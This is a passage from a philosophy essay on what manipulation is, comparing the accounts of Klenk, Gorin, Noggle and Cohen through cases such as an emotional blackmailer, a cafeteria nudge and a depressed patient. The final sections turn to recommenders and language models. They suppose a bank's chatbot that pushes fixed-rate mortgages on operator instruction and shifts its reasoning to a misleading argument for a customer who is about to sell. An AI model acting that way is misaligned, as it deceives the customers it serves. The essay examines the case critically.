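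Anne Barnhill, whose own theory belongs to the trickery family, describes a father who does something similar on purpose. In the case, which Klenk quotes, Mike thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter Janice to visit. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she ought to. She cancels the trip. Mike sincerely believes that Janice has reason to stay at home and to feel guilty, and if her parents' fear is real, she does have some reason to take it into account. But telling her once would have been enough to inform her, and he keeps repeating it because of its effect on her.

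Manne's Joan, whose extravagant presents are an unconscious attempt to make her relatives feel guilty, is even less deliberate. She believes that her relatives ought to pay her more attention, so she probably also thinks, at some level, that they have reason to feel guilty. If they visited more often, she might well give smaller presents. This suggests that she is guided by what she takes to be their reasons, in which case she is not a manipulator on the outcome version. On the means version, it matters why she gives lavish presents instead of telling her relatives that she feels neglected. If she does so because the presents make them uncomfortable in a way that an honest conversation would not, she manipulates them, whether or not she would recognize this explanation.

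Manne goes further and suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. Those who think manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan manipulates anyone, but it would be awkward to say this about everyone who lacks such an intention. The encyclopedia entry points out that small children sometimes seem manipulative before they can make complicated plans, and that for some adults manipulation is a habit or, in certain personality disorders, part of how they usually deal with people.

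An account based on what explains the influence can include all of them, but it might also include too many people. A newborn baby's crying has the function of affecting its parents, and the baby has no aim of revealing reasons to anyone. Klenk's 2024 statement requires only a function, so it seems to count the baby as a manipulator. Klenk could reply that crying has the function of letting parents know that the baby needs something, so it reveals reasons even though the baby does not intend it to. If functions can replace intentions in the account, they can presumably also do so in the baby's defence.

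### Barristers, job interviews and bedtime

Many people influence others in ways that seem innocent, although they know they would do the same whatever the other person's reasons were. The defences that worked for Lena don't work for them. A barrister defends a man accused of theft because he was next on her list. A debater argues for a motion because a coin came down heads. Both would have argued just as hard if they had thought nobody had any reason to agree with them, and the barrister may already think her client is guilty.

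The means version handles advocates better than the outcome version. The barrister wants the jurors to acquit, and they have reason to acquit if the prosecution has not proved its case, even if her client is a thief. She shows them that reason by pointing out the gaps in the evidence, but she leaves out everything that counts against him. The salesman's one-sided leaflet met Klenk's demand too, but her one-sidedness is less troubling than his because another advocate is there to present the other side.

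Whether she manipulates the jury therefore depends on how she picks her arguments. If she would gladly exploit the jurors' dislike of a witness's accent, and refrains only because the judge might intervene, she is like the trickster who gives rational voters good arguments because nothing else works. It seems right that some barristers manipulate juries and others don't, but the outcome version can't tell them apart, since all of them want an acquittal regardless. Its defenders might say that the trial as a whole follows the evidence, but that doesn't help the barrister, just as the magazine editor's checks on medical claims didn't help the advertiser.

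Shouted requests are a more awkward case for the account. In his 2024 statement, Klenk uses shouting "Hold the door!" as an example of influence that is not accidental. The man who shouts it wants to catch the lift. He has not considered whether the woman inside has reason to wait, and she may be late for an operation. His request may reveal a reason by itself, since she learns that someone is coming and would like her help. But he would probably have shouted even if the words had made her arm shoot out by reflex, before she understood them. If so, he did not shout in order to reveal a reason, and he is a manipulator by the strict test applied to the trickster.

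He relies on her understanding him, but a robber relies on his victim's understanding too, so this doesn't explain why the request is innocent. The explanation seems to be that the request leaves her free to say no easily, which has little to do with whether her reasons guided him.

Dressing up for a job interview is a standard counterexample to broad definitions of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that one well-dressed appearance is very weak evidence of what someone is like from day to day. The candidate would wear the suit whether or not he was the best person for the job, and he chooses it for the impression it makes, so he manipulates the interviewers on either version of the account. But he has a fairly good defence, because interviewers expect a suit, and wearing one shows that he knows the conventions and takes the interview seriously. That is a small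 but genuine reason to hire him. Arriving in gardening clothes would mislead them more. This defence would not cover an expensive watch borrowed for the day.

Courtship is harder to defend in this way. A man who chooses a restaurant for its flattering light is not giving his companion a reason to fall in love with him. According to the encyclopedia entry, Sarah Buss thinks that cultivating romantic love often involves manipulation and may require a lot of it. She concludes that manipulation and deception are common ways of dealing with people, often harmless and sometimes valuable.

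Parents of small children are in a similar position. A father tells his daughter that her coat is a dragon's skin, because she won't put it on and it is freezing outside. On the outcome version he doesn't manipulate her, because he is following her reasons. On the means version he does, because the dragon has nothing to do with the cold. Klenk accepts this verdict, but his view does not require the father to explain body temperature to a two-year-old. In the 2023 paper he notes that how influencers see their targets affects what counts as trying to reveal reasons to them. The father could open the front door and let her feel the air. At bedtime, when the reason for going upstairs is how she will feel tomorrow, he may have no similar way to show it to her.

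### When manipulation is wrong

Klenk replies that lovers and parents do manipulate, and that there is often nothing wrong with it. In his manuscript on interpersonal manipulation, he says that manipulation is wrong insofar as it violates norms that require persuasion in a particular context. Some philosophers include context in the definition of deception. Don Fallis, for example, holds that people deceive or bullshit only where others expect them to tell the truth, so an actor on a stage does neither. Klenk doubts that manipulation depends on context in this way, because friends who are teasing each other can manipulate each other even though nobody expects them to reveal reasons.

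Klenk also explains what makes manipulation wrong in the cases where it is wrong. Manipulators treat people like machines that sometimes happen to respond to reasons, and their targets get less chance to understand their situation and govern their own lives. Klenk regards this explanation as less demanding than theories on which manipulators wrong people by failing to care about their ends.

The effects on the target matter too. On the narrow reading, a target's vulnerability doesn't affect whether an influence is manipulation, but it can make the manipulation worse. Klenk imagines a world of omniscient, perfectly rational beings who would respond to their reasons whatever anyone did to them. They could still be indifferent to one another's reasons, but their indifference would hardly matter.

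His writings are not quite consistent about whether harmless manipulation is entirely innocent. In the manuscript, he says that lovers may manipulate each other "legitimately and without moral residue". In his 2022 chapter, which discusses what it is to *be* manipulated, he says that behaviour is manipulated only if an injustice explains it. When flirting manipulates someone, there must then be some injustice in it, perhaps a trivial one, but even a trivial injustice sounds like a moral residue.

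Baron's position, as the encyclopedia entry describes it, would let him keep part of both claims. She thinks some situations remove the presumption against manipulation, while in others something more important outweighs it. Misdirection in a football match wrongs nobody because the game removes the presumption, and flirting might be similar. Tricking an adult friend into seeing a doctor may be justified but still call for an apology.

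Accepting the verdict and appealing to context works well for lovers and for the dragon coat, where "manipulation" is at least a natural description. It does not work for Lena as she was before the silences began. She was not manipulating Omar then, and her advice may not have been harmless, since people who give medical advice ought to check it. She would be baffled if someone told her to stop manipulating her friends, but she would know what to do if he told her to read the trials. The better defence of Lena is that she was never indifferent to Omar's reasons. Defenders of the account should rely on that and keep the appeal to context for people who were indifferent.

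The appeal to context also leaves open which contexts require persuasion. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the two people, and that those terms vary between relationships. This fits advocates particularly well. A barrister may press one side of the case on a jury, which knows that she would have done so whatever the evidence. But when her client asks her in private whether to plead guilty, he needs advice that depends on the evidence.

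## Does the account miss manipulation that serves the target's reasons?

Some influencers take much more trouble than Lena did to find out what the target has reason to do, and they want her to do it because she has that reason. But they get her to do it by a method that has nothing to do with her reasons. If these people are manipulators, a theorist who asks only whether the target's reasons guide the influencer will miss them.

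### The depressed patient and the school cafeteria

Gorin's doctor seems to be one of them. Depression makes it hard for her patient to reach the decision that the patient's considered judgment favours, so the doctor words the options in a way that leads the patient to it. The tracking conditional is true of this doctor, since she would not have used that wording if the patient's considered judgment had gone the other way. She therefore does not manipulate the patient on the outcome version.

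Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates the patient, and suspects that people who disagree are assuming that manipulation is always wrong. He argues that it is not wrong here to any degree, because the patient is not currently responding well enough to reasons and the doctor is steering her towards something that good reasons support from the patient's own point of view.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a similar case less leniently. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. According to the entry, it is plausible both that Irving does the right thing on balance and that he should preferably have found another way. Gorin's point about the target's own reasons applies to Tonya too, so if her case is different, it must be because temptation impairs people less than severe depression does. Saying that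 Irving should have found another way makes sense only if something was wrong with his method, and the outcome version does not assess methods.

On the means version, it matters why the doctor chose her wording. Suppose depression makes the patient think only of the one person in ten who dies. If she hears that nine in ten survive, she may weigh the risk much as she would if she were well. The wording then helps her respond to her reasons. A doctor who chose it for that purpose is not manipulating her, but one who chose it because patients tend to say yes to it is manipulating her. Gorin writes both that the framing enhances the patient's rational capacities and that it is "a kind of proxy" for them, and whether it is manipulative depends on which description is right.

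In a simpler example from Klenk, the manager of a school cafeteria knows that pupils take more of whatever he puts in certain places, so he puts the healthy food there. He would not do this if the food were bad for them, so on the outcome version he does not manipulate them. On the means version he does, because the food's position does not show the pupils why it is worth eating.

Defenders of nudges often point out that the manager has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers with a story about a crowded subway train. Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The story shows that an influence can be unavoidable without everyone being free to exploit it, but not that the manager resembles Jones, who harms his rival. Klenk can also distinguish the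 manager from a colleague who puts the salad at eye level because that shelf is easiest to refill, and who affects what the pupils eat without trying to.

Noggle agrees with Klenk that the manager manipulates people, but for a different reason. He thinks the manager gets them to respond to something irrelevant, the salad's place on the shelf. Cohen replies that people with a short lunch break can't compare every dish, so taking a decent one in front of them is sensible. That seems right, and it makes the manager a purer example of benevolent manipulation, if he manipulates at all. Many people will think he doesn't. Defenders of the means version can only reply, as Klenk does about lovers and parents, that manipulation can be harmless.

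### Gorin's full definition

Gorin's 2018 chapter on paternalistic manipulation contains a definition that covers both the doctor and the manager. As Cohen quotes it, an influencer manipulates a target if he deliberately and non-coercively influences her to do something, and at least one of these conditions holds:

- He believes that she lacks sufficient reason to do it.
- He believes that she has sufficient reason to do it, but her reason does not motivate him.
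- Her reason does motivate him, but he deliberately leads her to do it in the light of some other reason.
- He exploits means of influence that do not reliably track reasons.

The malicious adviser meets the condition about lacking sufficient reason, and Colin meets the one about motivation. Nora, who recommends only suitable deals but sells them by flattery, leads her clients to act on something other than their real reasons. Gorin gives framing effects, powerful defaults and background music as examples of means that do not track reasons, so the doctor uses such means, and the manager probably does too.

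Gorin's definition is stricter than either version of the account. Piotr, who wants everyone to fix but persuades only by honest comparison, is not a manipulator on the means version, and Nora is not one on the outcome version. Both are manipulators on Gorin's definition. The definition also shows that Gorin does not rely on the tracking conditional alone. Cohen reads the condition about some other reason as describing an influencer who would have held back if the target had lacked sufficient reason, which is what the tracking conditional requires.

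As Cohen presents it, Gorin's explanation is that people need to do the right thing for the right reasons, or they lose touch with the reasons that should govern what they do. Cohen thinks this asks too much. A friendly pat on the shoulder may encourage a colleague in a difficult moment without reliably tracking her reasons, and nobody would call it manipulation. The means version handles the pat more easily because it does not classify methods by their nature. Klenk allows that a display of emotion can reveal reasons, and a pat can show someone that she has support.

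Cohen also describes a benevolent influencer whom he thinks Gorin's conditions are too weak to catch. Michael advises Rachel to stop looking for a job and take a master's degree until the market improves. He gives this advice because it is excellent, and he plans to do the same. But Rachel has a compulsive need to do the opposite of whatever he does, so he speaks unenthusiastically to keep her from guessing his plans. Cohen says Michael is acting manipulatively.

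On the means version, Michael probably isn't manipulating Rachel, because he uses the flat voice to let her consider the advice on its merits. It is hard to say whether this verdict is a mistake. Someone who keeps quiet about his own plans so that a friend can think for herself is usually being tactful. But Michael has worked out how Rachel's mind goes wrong and is managing her accordingly, and she might not like to find that out.

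In another of Cohen's cases, the method is clearly objectionable. You can't decide between two options, although one is plainly better by your own standards and you always end up choosing it. A friend worries that the better option will disappear while you hesitate, so she rushes and prods you until you are so anxious and irritated that you shout that you'll take it. She doesn't manipulate you on the outcome version, because she acts entirely for your sake, but she does on the means version, because she chose to make you anxious when she could have told you that time was short.

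### A threat that gives a good reason

All of these influencers serve the target's reasons by methods that do not reveal those reasons. A method that works only by giving the target a reason is a harder problem for the means version. In Klenk's example of emotional blackmail, Mark is a horrible cook who takes rejection badly. At lunch he tells his wife, Carola, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself."

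Klenk uses the case against the trickery account, because Mark need not be trying to give Carola a faulty belief, desire or emotion. He says his own account easily covers such pressure. But if Mark means what he says, the threat gives Carola a strong reason to eat, because she doesn't want him to get hurt. If it had given her no reason, perhaps because she no longer cared what happened to him, it would not have worked, and he would have tried something else. Both of Klenk's conditionals are therefore true of Mark. He would have dropped a method that revealed no reasons, and the method he chose would reveal reasons. By Klenk's formal rule, then, Mark does not manipulate Carola.

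If Mark is bluffing, he gives Carola only the appearance of a reason, so the second conditional is false and he does manipulate her. The rule therefore implies that emotional blackmailers don't manipulate their targets as long as they would carry out their threats, which can't be right.

Klenk's view that coercers rely on their victims' reasons makes the difficulty worse, because Mark relies on Carola's reasons just as Cody, the robber, relied on Valerie's. Klenk adds that manipulators also care about reasons as instruments, "though unlike a coercer", but he does not explain the difference. Mark seems to treat Carola's reasons as a coercer would.

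A defender could say that Mark creates a reason, whereas persuaders reveal reasons that already exist. Before the threat, Carola had no good reason to eat the food. But a woman who offers her neighbour's son ten pounds to wash her car also creates a reason, and she is not manipulating him. One difference is that the boy is no worse off if he refuses, whereas Mark has taken away Carola's option of skipping lunch without anyone getting hurt. This difference explains well what is wrong with the threat, but it has nothing to do with tracking reasons.

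The other repair is to hold the method's effectiveness fixed, which also dealt with the trickster and his rational voters. If the threat had made Carola eat by sheer fright, without giving her a reason, Mark would presumably still have used it. This makes both him and Cody manipulators. Klenk can accept that result, since he has accepted elsewhere that coercion may be a form of manipulation, but he then has to give up the contrast he draws in his manuscript between manipulators and coercers.

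Sentences of the form "If you do this, I will do that" are hard to classify in general. In Cohen's example, "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!", the speaker may be reminding a partner of the bad consequences of a choice, putting pressure on him or intimidating him. Because the words are the same in each case, Cohen concludes that only the context can separate persuasion, manipulation and coercion here. The means version gives some guidance about what to look for in the context. Suppose Mark has a history of hurting himself and tells Carola, on a calm morning, that he is at risk on days when they quarrel over meals. If he tells her because she ought to know, he is revealing a reason to her. If he tells her so that his lunch gets eaten, he is doing what he did before, only more quietly.

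### Noggle's Mistake Account

In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle argued that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, that is, against her own judgment about what is best. He could therefore define manipulation as the attempt to get someone to make a mistake. A trickster gets the target to adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion, and someone who pressures her gets her to choose what she herself thinks is worse. Noggle calls this the Mistake Account, and he defended it in his 2025 book and again in a 2026 article for the *Journal of Practical Ethics*.

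The theory suits milder threats than Mark's. Suppose he only threatens to sulk. Carola knows that the sulk will be over by teatime and that the fish will make her ill, and she thinks she shouldn't eat it. She eats it anyway because she can't face the next ten minutes of his sulking, so Mark has pushed her into a mistake.

His original threat is different, because it is worth putting up with a bad lunch to keep her husband from injuring himself. Noggle could say that Mark is coercing Carola, since the 2020 paper limits manipulative pressure to disincentives that fall short of coercion. That answer doesn't cover a case Cohen takes from Barnhill. Your partner wants to take the family camping and you don't. During the discussion, your partner asks the children whether they would like to go, and they cheer. You give in, rightly deciding that a trip you won't enjoy is better than letting them down.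 Your partner has manipulated you without coercing you.

Klenk's original conditionals miss this case too, since the children's cheers work by giving you a reason. The repaired conditional probably counts it as manipulation, because a partner who corners you this way would hardly mind if the cheering had worn you down without giving you a reason.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Noggle suggests in his book that the Mistake Account can be formulated in terms of tracking reasons. The natural formulation is that a manipulator gets the target to stop tracking her own reasons. Gorin and Klenk instead ask whether the *influencer* tracks those reasons or aims to reveal them. In the thermometer analogy, Noggle's manipulator holds a match under the thermometer, while Colin leaves it alone and never looks at it. The two theories often agree, because an influencer who ignores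 someone's reasons will often find it convenient to confuse her about them.

They disagree about an indifferent influencer who induces no mistake. Cohen describes Daphne, who would benefit greatly if her friend Gabby chose option D over option A. Gabby doesn't mind which she gets. Daphne doesn't want to leave it to chance, so she first recommends B, with reasons that Gabby finds sensible. Once Gabby has settled on B, C begins to look attractive, and a little rational persuasion is enough to move her to C. Later Daphne gives her the arguments for D, and Gabby accepts them without suspecting a plan.

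Cohen thinks Daphne manipulates Gabby without leading her into a mistake, since Gabby reasons well at every step and was content with D from the beginning. So on the Mistake Account, Daphne does not manipulate her. On the outcome version, she does if she would have pushed for D whether or not it suited Gabby. On the means version, the answer depends on whether Daphne chose the stages to help Gabby understand the options or because people give in more easily when pressed gradually. Cohen's description suggests the latter.

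Daphne looks manipulative partly because she is secretive. If she had told Gabby at the start that she wanted D and hoped to bring her round to it gradually, the accusation would be much weaker, as it was with the politician in Global Warming who explained her platform to the voters. A defender of the Mistake Account could say that Daphne's scheme does no damage, and that "manipulative" describes her character better than what she did to Gabby. This reply will not satisfy someone who thinks Colin manipulates his client, but it will probably satisfy someone who thinks he is an ordinary salesman, so the case of Daphne is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

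Benevolent influencers are a more serious problem for Noggle. In a 2018 paper that Cohen quotes, he distinguishes manipulative from innocent non-rational persuasion by whether the influencer is trying to improve or degrade the target's decision-making. Gorin's doctor is trying to improve it, so by this test she does not manipulate her patient. Noggle had said in 1996 that a psychologist who conditions a patient to have desires that fit the patient's own beliefs about her reasons is doing therapy, not manipulation.

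Cohen replies that something can be both. In Freud's account of transference, the patient directs childhood feelings for a parent towards the therapist, who uses them to uncover what the patient is struggling to hide. Cohen calls this covert seduction and wonders what would count as manipulation if it doesn't. This example helps Klenk less than the cafeteria did. If the therapist encourages these feelings to help the patient understand why she acts as she does, he may be trying to reveal her reasons to her, in which case he would not be a manipulator on the means version either.

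### Cohen's case against definitions

Cohen thinks cases like these will defeat any definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he treats manipulation as a cluster concept, with no set of necessary and sufficient conditions, only features that make an influence more or less like the paradigm cases. The metaphor of operating a person as if she were a mechanism holds the concept together. The features include getting into the target's head, exploiting her psychological vulnerabilities, lacking transparency, affecting her in unwanted ways, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. Many of these come in degrees, so there is no sharp line between manipulation and other influence. Felicia Ackerman defended a similar view in 1995, arguing that no single feature on her list was necessary or sufficient.

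This describes the benevolent cases rather well. The doctor exploits a vulnerability and doesn't tell the patient what she is doing, but the effect is one the patient would want. The cafeteria manager scores lower on every dimension. Mark hides nothing, but he scores high on exploiting vulnerability and on unwanted effects. People who hesitate to call the manager manipulative, but don't hesitate over Mark, are responding to a real difference between the two cases. Klenk, by contrast, holds that someone either manipulates or doesn't, and so has to explain the difference by saying that some manipulation is worse.

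Cohen's argument that no definition could work is less convincing. He claims that neither the process of influence nor its outcome settles whether someone is manipulating. In one of his examples, a speaker manipulates a listener through a flawless process: he presents a valid formal proof, expecting that the listener will fail to follow it and be too embarrassed to admit this. In another, which Cohen takes from Maimonides, a teacher misleads students without manipulating them, giving them an inaccurate explanation because they can't yet follow the accurate one.

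The means version gives the right verdict on both cases, because the speaker chose his proof to silence the listener and the teacher chose the inaccurate explanation to help the students understand. Cohen moves between process and outcome because he treats them as the candidates for a definition, but Klenk's test concerns why the influencer chose the process. Cohen also considers intention and thinks it insufficient too. Michael's flat voice may be Cohen's best evidence for that, since Michael has very good intentions towards Rachel.

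Cohen also objects that people need a prior grasp of manipulation before they can apply a definition of it. This is true of Klenk's definition, which requires deciding what counts as revealing a reason, but it is equally true of a list that includes how far an influence departs from what people would expect. Cohen (2025) observes in another chapter of his book, *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, that rational persuasion and non-argumentative influence are often aspects of the same act, since even a sound argument is delivered in some tone of voice. That is a good reason not to define manipulation as whatever isn't rational persuasion, but Klenk does not define it that way. He can ask why the speaker chose the tone as well as why she chose the argument.

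The dispute between Noggle and Cohen continues. De Marco and Davies announced two special issues on it in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, with four articles by Noggle and Cohen scheduled for September 2026 and commentaries by four other authors for March 2027.

Some philosophers doubt that much depends on the result. Barnhill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, suggests that applied ethicists should identify the specific feature of an influence that prompts the accusation and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. In the case of Gorin's doctor, the feature is that she chose the wording for her patient without telling the patient. The doctor could ask the patient about it after she recovers, and most people would care more about her answer than about whether "manipulation" was the right word. But this approach works only after someone has noticed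 the feature. Nothing Colin's client heard or decided would prompt an accusation, and Colin's conduct looks like a problem only in light of a theory about what guides influencers.

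## Can a system without intentions be indifferent to someone's reasons?

A woman who sells travel insurance online lets software design her checkout page. The software shows visitors different versions and keeps whichever sells most. After a month, the winning page adds insurance to every basket and offers a small grey link for removing it. The woman has never looked at the page and did not mean to trick anyone, and the software has no intentions. Yet if a designer had drawn the same page to catch inattentive customers, most people would call it manipulative.

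In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) uses automated tests against the trickery account, which requires an intention to lead people astray, because these tests involve no such intention. On the indifference view, influence is manipulative when the aim of revealing reasons plays no part in the choice of method. A seller who lets an automated test choose her page by sales alone may therefore be manipulating her customers, even if she doesn't know what the page looks like.

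Writers on technology find this account attractive because they can apply it without first deciding whether a machine has a mind. They would have to show that a system has wishes before they could show that it wishes to mislead people. But engineers usually know what their system selects for, and that may be enough to show that revealing reasons plays no part in how it selects its outputs.

The indifference view also puts less weight on the wording of messages. Klenk doubts that a text classifier, a program that sorts messages by their content, could reliably identify manipulative ones. "You promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder, and only its origin shows which. The classifier also couldn't distinguish Marta's advice from Colin's, since they gave their clients the same advice in the same words.

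### The functional reading

The checkout page example still involves a person, the woman who made a careless choice. Klenk also thinks a system can itself function manipulatively, because the goal of an influence and the aim behind its method can each be a function, meaning what something is there to do. Animals, automated systems and even simple artefacts can have goals in this sense.

Klenk's main example is the software that recommends videos on sites such as YouTube. Its "watch next" suggestions are there to keep people watching, so their effect is no accident, even if nobody chose a particular video for a particular viewer. In a 2024 Cardiff University blog post, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, Klenk grants that it is a metaphor to say the recommender wants you to stay on the site. He thinks the metaphor is justified because we can explain the system's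 behaviour by what it optimizes for. On his account, the suggestions are manipulative if the system's function is to hold viewers' attention and not to show them reasons for watching.

Klenk had argued for a similar conclusion in 2020. In *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, he borrowed a model in which the software and the user are players in a repeated game. The software chooses something to show, receives a reward that depends on the user's response, and adjusts its next choice. If the reward depends on clicks, Klenk said, the aim of maximizing engagement crowds out the aim of revealing reasons.

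A system can pursue two things at once, so "crowds out" is too strong. Suppose a recommender scores each video by the predicted number of minutes a viewer will watch, plus a weight *w* times the probability that she will later be glad she watched. For video A, the predictions are 12 minutes and a probability of 0.3. For video B, they are 9 minutes and 0.8. A scores 12 + 0.3*w* and B scores 9 + 0.8*w*, so the system recommends B only if *w* is greater than 6. If the engineers set *w* at 2, the viewer's later judgment is part of the formula but does not affect this choice, though it might affect a choice between two other videos. Whether her judgment plays a decisive role, as Klenk's test requires, can therefore vary from one suggestion to the next.

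The formula also leaves out how the system gets someone to watch. A viewer may be glad she watched a documentary she opened only because of a lurid, misleading picture. A large *w* would bring the recommender closer to satisfying the outcome version of the account, but on the means version it would still matter why the system showed her that picture.

Giving people reasons can also be the best way to engage them. The nutrition app Cronometer told new customers by email that people who logged at least one activity in their first week usually kept using the app. Klenk accepts that this gives customers a reason. But if the app sends the message only because it works best, he thinks its intention is to use whatever method makes the desired action most likely. The app is then like the trickster who gives rational voters good arguments.

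Klenk also made a broader argument in his 2020 paper. He doubted that such software could grasp reasons, because it has only correlations, such as that users between 25 and 30 tend to like travelling, and one cannot simply infer what people have reason to do from how they behave. If software cannot grasp reasons, he argued, it cannot aim to reveal them, so its interactions with people are necessarily manipulative.

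The functional reading undermines this argument. A smoke alarm understands nothing, but its function is to alert people to a reason to leave the building. If a system can have the goal of keeping people watching without understanding what watching is, another can have the goal of revealing reasons without understanding any. The argument was also about software that matched users with products, whereas a language model can set out the considerations for and against a decision when someone describes her situation. She can learn her reasons from it whether or not it understands them.

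### What is wrong with indifference?

A thermostat is also indifferent to people's reasons. It warms a room whether the people there ought to be working, sleeping or leaving. Klenk's definition does not make it a manipulator, because its function is to control the temperature, and people taking off their jumpers is a side effect. But suppose a casino sets its thermostat to the temperature at which gamblers stay longest. The setting's function is now to keep them there, and it reveals no reason to stay, so it is manipulative on the functional reading. The device works as it did before, and only the explanation of the setting has changed.

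An alarm clock is harder for the functional reading to handle. Its function is to get someone out of bed, and a piercing noise does this whether or not she has a reason to get up. If an influence is manipulative whenever it has a goal and pursues it by a means that is not there to reveal reasons, the clock manipulates its owner. Nobody thinks it does, presumably because she chose the noise herself the night before, so her own reasons explain why it rings even though the clock is indifferent to them.

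Klenk mentions people who might willingly adopt a health assistant that uses effective but manipulative tactics, and leaves open whether this trade-off would be legitimate. The alarm clock example suggests that in some of these cases the tactics may not be manipulative at all. A user who asks the assistant to nag her about exercise has chosen both the outcome and the method. If she asks only for help getting fit, and the assistant uses shame because it finds that shame works best, she has chosen only the outcome.

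Indifference is a fault only in something that ought to be responsive, just as we call a man blind if he cannot see but would not call a stone blind. Colin's indifference matters more than the market trader's because people rely on him for advice. A machine's indifference may likewise matter more when people rely on it for advice. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that generative systems invite people to experience their outputs as if they came from someone with intentions and understanding. This can affect people even if they don't believe it. They confide in chatbots and take advice from them, which they don't do with thermostats.

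Recommenders fall somewhere in between. Viewers may reasonably take a list of ten videos headed "Recommended for you" as a judgment about what suits them, whereas the same list headed "Most watched" shows them what other people chose. Only the "Recommended for you" heading invites viewers to rely on the system as they would on an adviser, so indifference to their reasons is a more serious fault under that heading.

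People's reliance on a system explains why indifference matters more in some systems than in others, but it does not fully solve the problem with Klenk's definition, which does not mention wrongness. If reliance affects only wrongness, the alarm clock still counts as a manipulator, though a harmless one. A defender could add reliance to the definition, so that a system manipulates only if it takes the place of an adviser or persuader. But then the casino's thermostat would no longer count as manipulative, since gamblers do not rely on it for anything. It seems better to leave reliance out and add that the target must not have chosen the method for herself.

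### Other views of manipulation without intent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists several views of systems that influence people in ways nobody intended. One is that manipulation requires no particular state of mind. Another is that it requires intent, so these systems do not manipulate anyone. According to the entry, many readers will probably dislike both answers. The first has trouble explaining why some causes of bad decisions are not manipulators. The second implies that the checkout page would be manipulative if a designer had drawn it but is not when software selects it, although customers see the same page.

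Klenk illustrated both problems in his 2022 chapter by changing the plot of *Othello*. Making Iago a cyborg would not seem to change what is wrong with Othello's beliefs. But if a bad dream had made Othello suspect Desdemona, his story would be tragic without anyone having manipulated him. Klenk used these cases to argue that people are manipulated when an injustice explains what they do. The functional reading also distinguishes the cases, because the cyborg's hints have the function of making Othello jealous and the dream has no function. However, readers probably picture a cyborg that schemes, and so has intentions, so the example is weak evidence about systems without them.

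Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson take a position between the two extremes. According to the encyclopedia entry, they hold that manipulation in the fullest sense requires intent, but allow that technologies can manipulate in a looser sense. Klenk cites the same 2022 work for its discussion of a concept of manipulation that doesn't refer to intention. The two descriptions are compatible, since one can propose a looser concept while accepting that the ordinary one involves intent.

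Another blog post, Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, gives a simple argument for loosening the concept of manipulation. It reports that most philosophers who write about manipulation require the manipulator to intend to get the target to do something and to show too little concern for her as an agent. An Instagram algorithm seems to have no intentions, and its makers need not have had manipulative ones, yet it may still be manipulative. This suggests dropping the intention requirement and keeping something like the lack of concern.

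Nyholm (2022), in *Technological Manipulation and Threats to Meaning in Life*, starts from Marcia Baron's account of manipulation as recklessness. He considers four views of technological manipulation and settles on a hybrid, according to which technologies can relate to people in "manipulation-like" ways. He asks whether this threatens people's chances of meaningful lives, relationships and work. Showing that a technology is "manipulation-like" may be enough for that question, since a chatbot that keeps a lonely man from seeing his friends deprives him of their company whether or not it manipulates him in the full sense.

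The label matters more when people are deciding whom to blame or what to prohibit. If "manipulation-like" means only that the effects resemble those of manipulation, the label leaves open whether the moral presumption against manipulation applies. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than we ordinarily apply to people, and he offers new characterizations of AI deception and manipulation to support those standards.

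The encyclopedia entry's last suggestion is that an algorithm would be manipulative, even if nobody designed it to be, when its designer did not take enough care to keep it from interacting with people in manipulative ways. This puts responsibility on someone who can do something about the problem, and it fits the case of the woman with the checkout page. But it presupposes that we can already tell which ways of interacting are manipulative, so it can't be a definition. It also counts designers as manipulators, or their products as manipulative, because of an oversight. A designer who never thought of the danger is more like Lena, who recommended her migraine diet without checking it, than like Colin. And if a very careful team builds a recommender that still learns to exploit people, the suggestion implies that the recommender is not manipulative.

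### Where to look in a language model

The video recommender scores videos and shows the one with the highest score, so it was fairly clear what explained each suggestion. A language model's reply might be explained by its training, its instructions or its reasoning, and these explanations do not always agree. The developer trains the model to produce replies that earn a high reward. An operator, usually a company that builds a product on the model, writes the instructions. Many models also write out some reasoning before they answer.

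Suppose a bank uses a language model to talk to customers about mortgages. The developer trained the model by rewarding replies that human raters judged accurate and helpful. The bank earns more from five-year fixed rates, so it instructs the model to recommend one to every customer. A woman writes that she plans to stay in her house for many years and could not afford higher payments. The model's reasoning includes the points that the penalty for leaving early is unlikely to affect her and that she needs predictable payments. It recommends fixing the rate and explains why.

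If we look only at the bank's instructions, this case is the same as Colin's, since the bank would have had the model say the same thing to anyone. The reasoning makes it more like Marta's. The training is harder to classify, because raters who check whether an explanation is sound will reward replies that reveal reasons, but raters in a hurry may reward replies that merely sound confident.

Training produces a model's dispositions, but where a disposition came from does not settle what guides it now. Natural selection favoured parents who cared for their children because they left more descendants, but it does not follow that a mother nursing a sick child is indifferent to what the child needs. Similarly, a developer who rewards a model for persuading people might end up with one that attends closely to their circumstances, or with one that mentions their circumstances only because doing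 so is persuasive. The reward is the same in both cases, so knowing the reward is not enough to tell whether the model is indifferent to people's reasons.

The bank's instructions do not settle the matter either. Suppose another customer is about to sell her house. If the model warns her about the penalty despite its instructions, the bank has tried to manipulate her and failed. If it recommends fixing and its reasoning shifts to finding a different argument, such as that rates this low will never come back, then its reasoning was directed at following the instructions all along. The model is then like the Colin who learned a second pitch, and its sensible explanation to the first customer is much less reassuring.

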